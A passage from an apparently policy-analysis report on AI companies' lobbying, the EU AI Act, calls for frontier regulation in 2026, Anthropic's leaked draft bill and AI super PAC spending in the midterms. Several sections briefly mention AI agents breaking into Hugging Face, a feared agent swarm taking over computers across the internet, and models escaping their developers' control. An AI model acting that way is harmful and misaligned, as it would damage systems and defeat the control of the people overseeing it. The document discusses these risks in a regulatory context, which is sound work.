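| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Businesses cited mostly websites, while universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work. More than half of the commenters cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them produced 55 percent of these self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

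The result is evidence against the fear that companies overwhelm agencies with technical literature. It is much weaker evidence against the fear that matters most in AI, which is that companies influence officials by choosing what private information to share. A company's most valuable information is about its own unreleased models, and often there is no published source to cite for it. A letter without citations could include or leave out a test result that would change an official's mind. Trade associations also cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did, so some companies may leave the documented arguments to their associations.

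The study's title refers to experts who widen the range of options officials consider, and the researchers put civil society groups in this category because these groups cite many kinds of sources. That seems too generous, since a group can cite forty sources that all favour one policy. The researchers also could not measure whether the comments changed any rule, partly because many of the proposals had not led to regulation. Even an agency's reply to a comment would be weak evidence that the comment changed the rule. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules and found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, according to a summary by Tran and colleagues. Agencies may cite comments mainly to protect a rule against lawsuits.

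### Jobs, grants and committees

Officials join AI companies and take their contacts with them, and company staff enter government. Many AI lobbyists learned technology policy in earlier government jobs, according to Bloomberg Government. Hiring from the industry helps governments understand AI, so these moves alone are weak evidence of regulatory capture.

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann ran a better test in another field. They studied American patent examiners, many of whom later work for the law firms whose applications they judge, and found that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms. A similar test for AI would need many comparable decisions by the same officials, and few AI regulators have made enough.

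Research funding is harder to trace to a policy because the influence passes through several people. A company pays for a laboratory, the laboratory studies some questions and neglects others, and a legislator's staff read what it publishes. In drug research, reviewers can look for a sponsor's influence by comparing company-sponsored trials with independent trials of the same product. AI companies have more control over independent research than drug companies do. Outsiders often cannot run an experiment without access to the company's model or computers, and comparing the existing studies cannot show what the missing ones would have found.

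Companies also have seats on bodies that advise governments. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security appointed a board to advise it on AI in critical infrastructure. Its 22 members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company. The board mainly produced voluntary recommendations. The companies would have preferred these to binding rules, but the department had little power to issue binding rules anyway. Standards bodies can have more effect, since a law may state a goal such as "accuracy" and leave engineers, many of them employed by the companies, to define how to meet it. The EU's AI Act relies heavily on such standards.

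### What businesses and others wanted from the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and puts strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. Justo-Hanani (2022), in *The politics of Artificial Intelligence regulation and governance reform*, attributes the proposal to economic competition with other powers, the EU's own institutions, and the preferences of interest groups and other actors within Europe. The EU also wanted one set of rules for its whole market, which suits companies that would otherwise face 27 national laws.

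An explanation with three causes is hard to refute, but this one fits the record, in which industry was one influence among several. It also covers only the period before general-purpose models such as GPT-4 became the main subject of dispute.

The Commission's 2020 public consultation provides unusually good evidence of what each side wanted at the start, because everyone answered the same questions. The sample contains 505 replies from companies and other organisations in the EU. Respondents rated six possible dangers of AI and six mandatory requirements, such as human oversight, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The table gives the estimated average ratings.

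| | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and their associations | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Universities and research institutes | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Campaign and consumer groups | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Others, including trade unions | 4.6 | 4.8 |

Businesses were less worried than other groups and wanted looser rules, but on average they still rated mandatory requirements as important. Technology companies rated them about as important as other businesses did. The gap between businesses and other groups was wider in countries with a strong AI industry, where companies had more to lose.

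So the dispute in 2020 was about how strict the law should be, and few organisations opposed having one. But a company can call a requirement important in a questionnaire without committing to anything, so its requests when officials start writing the details are a better guide to its interests.

### The fight over general-purpose models

OpenAI's public and private positions differed. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, toured the world calling for AI regulation. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents showing that the company had asked EU officials to weaken the AI Act. In a September 2022 paper, OpenAI argued that its model GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, though it could have high-risk uses. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments. OpenAI replied that it had sent its comments at policymakers' request and that it supported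 the EU's goal of safe AI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*.

The release of ChatGPT that November made the question urgent. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version of the Act that gave developers of general-purpose models their own duties without treating all such models as high-risk. About 150 executives of European companies, including Siemens and Renault, protested in an open letter that the Act would hurt Europe's competitiveness.

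Some of the strongest resistance came from governments. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of such models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. This was close to what the startups Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, wanted. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. His role is an obvious example of the revolving door, but President Macron had his own reason to protect Mistral, which was one of the few European companies that might compete with OpenAI. The negotiators reached a deal in December.

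| Request | Who made it | Result in the final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Accepted |
| Codes of conduct instead of binding duties | France, Germany and Italy, with support from startups | Rejected, though following an official code is one way to comply |
| Exempt open-source models | Mistral and other open-source developers | Partly accepted, but not for models with systemic risk |
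| Set out broad principles and leave the details to experts | About 150 executives | Mostly rejected |
| Make developers reveal what they trained on | Publishers, musicians and other rights holders | Partly accepted, as a public summary |

PYMNTS calls OpenAI's argument about high-risk systems successful, and the final text matches it. But the change also had a defensible public reason: most people use a general-purpose model for harmless tasks, and the high-risk duties were written for specific uses. Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, has warned that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not establish capture. The documents prove what OpenAI asked for and when, but not that EU officials would have decided otherwise without the request.

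The companies' defeat on codes of conduct is easier to interpret, because Parliament got binding duties even though three of the EU's largest governments backed the companies' position. Developers must document their models and respect copyright law, and those with the most capable models must also test them for systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

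### The attempt to delay the Act

The political mood in Brussels changed soon after the Act became law. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw a separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI. Csernatoni (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment that May, described a shift towards deregulation that risked weakening democratic oversight. European leaders feared falling further behind the United States and China, and the Trump administration was attacking EU technology rules.

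In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the Act's main duties by two years. A Commission spokesman promptly ruled out any pause. In November, however, the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk AI, most of which were due to begin in August 2026. Most would begin by December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices by August 2028. The proposal, which needed approval from Parliament and the member states, did not change the start date of the duties for general-purpose AI.

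Companies had asked for a two-year delay, and the Commission offered up to 16 months on most of the high-risk duties. The reversal within four months looks like a response to pressure, but Csernatoni had described the shift before the letter, so the letter cannot have started it. The Commission said the technical standards were not ready, which was true, and companies could hardly prepare for duties that nobody had defined in detail. Many of the experts writing those standards were company employees, so industry might have gained from their slow progress. But standards committees normally work slowly on difficult subjects, so the pace does not suggest that companies stalled deliberately.

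### Industries on both sides

Companies often want different things from AI policy. When the EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft agreed to sign it. Meta refused, and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety. POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, told it that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

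Other industries lobby for stricter AI rules. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as Nvidia did, according to Bloomberg Government. A group that collects royalties for songwriters paid lobbyists more than Apple or Anthropic did. Musicians and publishers want AI companies to pay for the work they train on. Their success in the AI Act shows that money from outside the AI industry can make a rule stricter.

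Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues that professions and older industries have much to gain from AI rules. This is close to Stigler's original point, since the best evidence for his theory comes from occupational licensing. A state that lets only licensed people give a certain kind of advice protects clients from bad advice, but it also protects licence holders from cheaper competitors.

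Illinois passed a law of this kind in August 2025. It forbids companies to offer AI therapy and lets licensed therapists use AI only for limited tasks. The state's association of social workers supported it. The law has an obvious safety purpose, given the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, and social workers know more than most people about what can go wrong in therapy. But it also bans AI therapists that might prove safe, and people who cannot afford a human therapist would lose the most. Evidence on how well such products work would show how much of the ban protects patients.

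## Companies that ask to be regulated

Unlike the Illinois social workers, who supported rules for a competitor, the largest AI companies have repeatedly asked to be regulated themselves. A company could have several reasons for this, and each would lead it to prefer a different kind of rule.

| Reason | Rule the company should want | What it should resist |
|---|---|---|
| To raise rivals' costs | Fixed costs for every developer | Exemptions for small firms |
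| To replace many state laws with one | A federal law that overrides them | Stricter state laws on top |
| To limit liability | Compliance as a defence in court | Full liability for damage |
| To win trust | Visible, inexpensive commitments | Disclosure of embarrassing details |
| To stop a race it cannot leave alone | Limits on all leading developers at once | Limits on itself alone |
| Because it believes the danger is real | Whatever reduces the danger, even at its own expense | Weak rules that block stronger ones |

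A company may also ask for regulation because it expects a law to pass anyway and wants to help write it. That reason grew stronger in November 2026, when Democrats won control of Congress. Their leaders had joined calls for an AI bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

Trust has commercial value. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 74 percent of Americans said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and 91 percent wanted safety guardrails. A reputation for safety also helps with hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many recruits chose the company because of one of its responsible practices.

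### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described a common alliance behind regulation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from these bans because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping them.

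Such an alliance can also determine which version of a rule passes. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal-fired power plants had to remove a set share of the sulphur from their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, while eastern mining companies and miners, whose coal was high in sulphur, wanted to stop power companies from switching to cleaner western coal. A simple limit on emissions would also have made the air cleaner, but power companies could have met it by switching to western coal. One way to find the bootleggers' influence is therefore to look for the parts of a rule that its moral purpose does not require.

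In AI policy, the Baptists are mainly safety groups and independent researchers, and the companies are the suspected bootleggers. But a company can be both, since its managers may fear a disaster and also profit from a rule meant to prevent it. Yandle's account explains why a rule gets support, but it does not imply that the Baptists are wrong about the harms of alcohol.

### What the companies and their staff asked for

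In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28 and the first large appeal of 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building its successors. Many such employees own shares in their companies, so a slowdown could cost them money, although signing a letter requires little of them.

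Six weeks later, Amodei (2026), the employees' best-known employer, used their phrase as the title of an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the break-in at Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

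Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. He said coordination would let companies work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", but that some of it would need government support for legal reasons. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, since rivals that agree to slow production can look like a cartel.

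In his November 30 essay, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and government involvement in the pace of development. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He still opposed a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

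The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to prove that its safeguards work before passing each limit. They warned that even a perfectly aligned system "may also be beyond our control", as VandeHei and Allen report. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

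### The replies from the right and the left

David Sacks's first reply, in September, was that companies that want to slow down can do so without the government. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presents this as proof that the companies were bluffing. It would be proof if the danger came only from each company's own models, but a company that believes its rivals' models are also dangerous gains little safety by slowing down alone, and it loses customers. Sacks's reply is still a fair test of how much a company will give up before a law compels it.

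In November Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because it consisted of "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He said it would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses use.

People who want stricter regulation distrust the companies too. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump foolish for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned, and notes that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

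In the *American Prospect* article *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest that money could be the real reason for the companies' calls for regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI spend heavily, and a slowdown that also bound their rivals might let them spend less without falling behind. Wimbish and Dayen describe the companies' plan for a self-regulatory body as "cartelization" and prefer using existing laws.

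The financial explanation fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of $10 billion. Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters when Amodei wrote his first essay, according to Karpf. Investors did not seem to expect big savings either. The brokerage Wedbush thought the November essay would have little near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue or computing costs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The worry about a cartel is stronger, because companies that agree privately to slow down could also keep prices high. A public limit set by a government would reduce that risk.

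On November 18, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They had collected more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. This alliance also joined people with quite different aims, including safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster.

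### The capture argument, premise by premise

Sacks's charge depends on four claims:

1. The rules would cost smaller firms more, relative to their size, than the companies asking for them.
2. Those companies would gain more from weaker competition than the rules would cost them.
3. Their support would help to pass the rules or shape the text.
4. The public would lose more from weaker competition than it gained in safety.

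If compliance costs every firm F a year, a firm with revenue R spends F/R of its revenue on compliance, so the burden is heavier for smaller firms. The table shows the effect of exempting firms with revenue below $500 million when F is $10 million. The figures are illustrative.

| Firm | Yearly revenue | F/R without an exemption | F/R with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |
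| Medium-sized developer | $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Startup | $20 million | 50% | 0% |

Without an exemption, the rule could easily bankrupt the startup. With it, the startup pays nothing and has a small advantage over the large developer. But the exemption shifts the burden to firms that grow past the limit. If profits before compliance costs are 10 percent of revenue, a firm just below the $500 million limit earns almost $50 million. Once it crosses the limit, it pays $10 million to comply, so it needs $600 million in revenue to earn $50 million again.

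Sacks complained that the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October treated models trained with more than 10^25 calculations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A rough estimate supports his point about computing. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second needs about 7 million hours to reach 10^25. At $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. Spending $10 million on compliance would seriously burden such a startup unless the law also exempted firms with low revenue, as SB 53 does from its strictest duties.

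The low threshold does have a safety rationale, however. EconoTimes puts leading models at about 10^27 calculations, a hundred times the threshold. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models have typically been too high. He put most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, below 10^26. If he is right, a higher threshold of 10^26 could miss some of the most capable models.

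Sacks's point about custom models concerns the number of models a firm has as well as its size. If each model needs its own $1 million assessment, a laboratory with five models pays $5 million and a firm with 200 custom models pays $200 million. This would matter if the law counted every customised version as a new frontier model, but much less if it counted only the calculations the firm itself performed, because customising an existing model usually takes far fewer than 10^25.

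The claim that large companies would gain comes from a theory that Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm can profit from a cost that falls on its whole industry if the cost hurts rivals more and lets the firm raise its prices or sell more. In the example, the large developer would recover its $10 million if weaker competition raised its revenue by 0.02 percent at no extra cost. But a fixed cost doesn't change prices while every competitor stays in the market, so the developer would gain only if some firms left or never entered. Anthropic's closest competitors, such as OpenAI and Google, can all afford an audit. Sacks has argued that small, specialised models put pressure on the large companies' prices, so the large companies might still gain considerably if the firms making those models disappeared.

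The speed limit would cost the large developer far more than an audit. Suppose a new model would add 20 percent to the developer's revenue of $50 billion, and the limit delays it by 75 days. The delay would cost $10 billion × 75/365, or about $2 billion, which is 200 times the cost of the audit. A small firm whose models do not help to build better ones would lose nothing. So this part of Amodei's plan would hurt the leading companies most, although they would lose fewer customers if all of them had to wait.

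Altman and Brockman's limits would also bind the most capable developer first. That developer might well be their competitor Anthropic, which Karpf considered to be winning the race in September. A company in second place has a commercial reason to want a limit on how far ahead anyone can get.

The evidence for the claim about influence is weak so far, because Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. In California, Anthropic's requests matched many of the changes to SB 1047, but most of those changes weakened the bill rather than raising rivals' costs.

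Whether the public would lose from the plan depends on how large the danger is. Any estimate of a rule's cost should include higher prices and the products that startups never launch, as Peltzman's estimate did for drugs. We can't tell from Sacks's arithmetic about fixed costs whether the public would lose, and anyone who calls the plan regulatory capture is assuming that it would.

### Anthropic's draft bill

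The leaked draft is better evidence of what Anthropic wants from Congress than the company's essays, because lawyers could have used the draft's wording directly. Politico published it on October 16, and safety advocates found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the bill Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one.

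Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would not have to defer to the department or to outside evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

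The draft would not require the outside evaluators to have a licence, and the companies they judged could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but it would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Hashim did find some parts stronger than the FRONTIER Act, including those on company security and automated AI research.

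These clauses mostly protect developers from the government rather than from small competitors, so they don't fit Sacks's version of regulatory capture well. Hashim attributes them to Anthropic's experience with the Trump administration, which had been fighting the company over military use of its models. Fear that the government will act arbitrarily is a legitimate reason to want a judge involved, but it doesn't explain why evaluators should need no licence.

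Anthropic gave several accounts of the draft. In October a spokesperson told Politico that it represented proposals the company had advocated since June, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that in December Amodei said some congressional offices had asked for the text, he had not read it, and his staff had gone beyond their task. If the draft represented months of advocacy, a staff mistake can explain only some of its wording.

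Amodei's November essay was stricter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wrote that compliance should not protect companies from liability. A company seeking a liability shield would be expected to say the opposite, but the test will be whether Anthropic defends both positions when a bill is close to passing.

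The draft also illustrates Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge's accusation in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies use safety techniques, such as evaluations of their own models, to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Sacks fears that rules will be too expensive and Yew and Judge fear that they will be too weak to matter, but one law could have both faults, for example by requiring costly audits that no dangerous model would fail. Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) argues that AI safety rules are especially vulnerable to capture. That is a good reason to check who wrote each clause, but it is not evidence that capture has happened.

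### Conduct that separates sincere from strategic support

A public request for regulation commits a company to little, so its conduct is better evidence of its motives. A company that sincerely fears the danger should back rules that bind it more than its competitors, accept some costs before anyone else does, and keep supporting a bill once it contains enforceable requirements. The table compares Anthropic and OpenAI on measures where both took a position.

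| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Asked for large cuts, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it and preferred federal rules |
| SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed it days before it passed | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements instead |
| RAISE Act (2025) | A co-founder criticised the stricter June version, and the company welcomed the weaker one | Also welcomed the weaker version |
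| Federal override of state AI laws (2025) | Amodei publicly opposed a ban on state laws without federal rules | Asked the White House for relief from state laws |
| Senate Commerce Committee talks (September 2026) | Sceptical, because the industry might end up policing itself | The most supportive company |

The last row comes from Gold and Wu (2026), *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. One of Anthropic's objections to the RAISE Act was that the bill could hurt smaller companies, which fits poorly with Sacks's theory. A company that wanted to burden startups would have had no reason to raise that objection, except perhaps to make its other objections look less selfish.

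OpenAI's general appeals for regulation differ more from its positions on particular laws. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most capable models. A year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which required no licence. In May 2025 Altman told another committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Even a sincere preference for one federal law over fifty state laws does not explain the change of mind about federal approval. It also gives no reason to treat OpenAI's appeal of November 2026 as a better guide than the earlier ones to what the company will do next.

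Other companies are no more consistent. Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Elon Musk supported it, but in May 2026 he reportedly helped persuade Trump to cancel the signing of a mostly voluntary order. Four months later, he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

Anthropic has accepted some constraints on its own. It began working with embedded evaluators without waiting for a law and delayed the first stage of training its next model for six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the company already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit internally. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that outside pressure sometimes forces it to act.

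These burdens are real but much smaller than those the company asks the law to impose. A 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait in Amodei's proposal. The embedded evaluators also have less power than the bank supervisors Amodei compares them to, because, as Karpf points out, bank supervisors are backed by government penalties. Anthropic has also dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which would have been its greatest sacrifice. This pattern fits a company that takes the danger seriously but is unwilling to fall far behind its competitors, which is also the situation in which a binding law would help most. It fits almost as well with a company that is making moderate sacrifices to gain a good reputation.

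### Whether the warning is true

Even conclusive proof of a company's motive would not show whether AI is dangerous. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is as great as a company says. If the company profits from warnings and would issue one 90 percent of the time whether or not the danger was real, its warning should leave the observer's estimate at 20 percent, neither higher nor lower. Now suppose a warning would harm the company, so that it would issue one 90 percent of the time if the danger was real but only 30 percent of the time if it was not. A warning would then raise the probability to 43 percent (0.18 ÷ 0.42).

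A company may have a legal reason to publish a warning that seems to be against its interests. Anthropic mentioned the risk that AI could end humanity in its draft prospectus for investors. A company about to sell shares does not normally want to frighten buyers, but leaving out a serious risk can expose it to lawsuits, so a careful lawyer would include the warning even if the managers doubted it.

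METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, so nobody has to take Amodei's word that it happened. Outsiders can check his prediction of what a stronger swarm could do within a year only by testing newer models.

Critics of these companies can also have a commercial interest. Sacks co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in startups, the kind of company he says the rules would hurt. Regardless of that interest, his calculation about fixed costs is right for a law without a revenue exemption, but wrong for the smallest firms under a law that has one.

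## Election money and voters

AI companies, their investors and their critics also spent money to influence who would write the rules. In the November 2026 US midterm elections, they did so mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two rival networks of super PACs spent most of the money.

### Leading the Future and Public First

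| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic ($20 million in February 2026, not for election spending), Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Aim | Light rules and one national standard that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no override of state laws without adequate federal ones |
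| Committee for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Committee for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the election. Its fundraising totals vary with what is counted. In April the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, but two months later Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put the total at just over $75 million. Announced totals can include promised gifts that donors later cancel. Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff.

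Public First started some months later to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic gave its $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not disclose its donors. The ban on using this money in elections may matter less than it seems, because a group that gets $20 million for public education can spend more of its other money on campaigns.

The two networks agree on more than their advertisements suggest. Both favour some guardrails and want to protect children online, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. They disagree most about whether Congress should override state laws and what it should replace them with.

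### How spending can matter without winning seats

Both networks copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Fairshake built up a huge fund, used it to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules, and gave money to friendly candidates in both parties.

Punishing one candidate can frighten hundreds of others. Suppose a member of Congress thinks that sponsoring a strict AI bill brings a 5 percent chance of a hostile advertising campaign, which would lower the chance of re-election by 10 percentage points. Sponsoring the bill would then lower the member's chance of re-election by half a percentage point on average. Because most bills fail anyway, the member may see little reason to take even this small risk. A rival network that defends sponsors reduces the risk.

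Deterrence is hard to observe because legislators who are deterred don't introduce their bills. But it was clearly incomplete in 2026, when members of both parties sponsored several bills on frontier models. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI money and won his state Senate primary in June.

Donors can gain gratitude and access by giving money to candidates who would win anyway. A network that does this can also claim that the candidates it supports usually win.

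A super PAC can also choose what its advertisements are about. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican committee spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the advertisement did not explicitly mention AI, only technology investment to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination, but his voters may not have known that AI investors had paid for the advertisement, so his victory is little evidence of their views on AI.

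### The New York primary

The most expensive fight was over the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, entered the race in October 2025 to succeed the retiring Jerry Nadler. Leading the Future made him its main target. By February it had spent $1.1 million on attacks, and in one it said that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Public First then spent an initial $450,000 to support him.

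Leading the Future eventually spent about $8 million against Bores. Stan puts Public First's spending for him at about $15 million, while Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts $19 million from all groups that favour AI safety rules. By either figure, Bores had about twice as much AI money behind him as against him.

One rival, Micah Lasher, also a state legislator, used this support against Bores in a debate. He said Bores was telling voters only about the AI company that wanted to defeat him, and not about Anthropic or the cryptocurrency billionaire who was also helping him (Fortune (2026)). The billionaire, Chris Larsen, is an investor in Anthropic.

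On June 23 Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres, so Leading the Future had helped defeat one advocate of regulation, but another had won. The group had not endorsed any of Bores's rivals, and it did not celebrate the result.

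Nathan Calvin of Encode argues that the attacks helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), he says Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. His argument is plausible, since the attacks made Bores nationally known. But they also brought him at least $15 million in support, and nobody can separate the effect of the attacks from that of the money.

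The result does not show that the attacks worked either. Lasher had once worked for Nadler, who supported him, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave $10 million to help him. These advantages could explain his victory without any AI money. Other politicians could draw opposite lessons from the race, since sponsoring a strict AI law may attract $8 million in attacks but also twice that in support.

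### Counting wins and losses

After the November election, many reports said that the cryptocurrency and AI industries had spent $250 million. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes about $170 million of that to cryptocurrency. White's tracker puts AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, an average of about $1.2 million per seat. That average is misleading because more than a quarter of the money went to the fight over Bores.

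Win rates are even easier to misread, because a group can get a high one by giving small sums to candidates in safe seats. Fairshake's spokesman said that its side had won 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. White, whose count differs slightly, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to candidates who lost.

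AI groups mostly avoided close races in the autumn. The two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, but Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Another reason to concentrate on primaries is that in a safe district the dominant party's nominee is almost certain to win in November.

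The table lists the competitive general elections involving AI money that White, in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, had marked as decided by the next morning. Some of the spending took place in the primaries.

| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for the Republican | Democrat |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for the Republican | Democrat |
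| Maine Senate | $810,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for the Republican, from Public First | Republican |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for the Republican, from Public First | Democrat |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against the Republican, from Public First, and $977,000 for the Democrat, from Larsen's group | Democrat |
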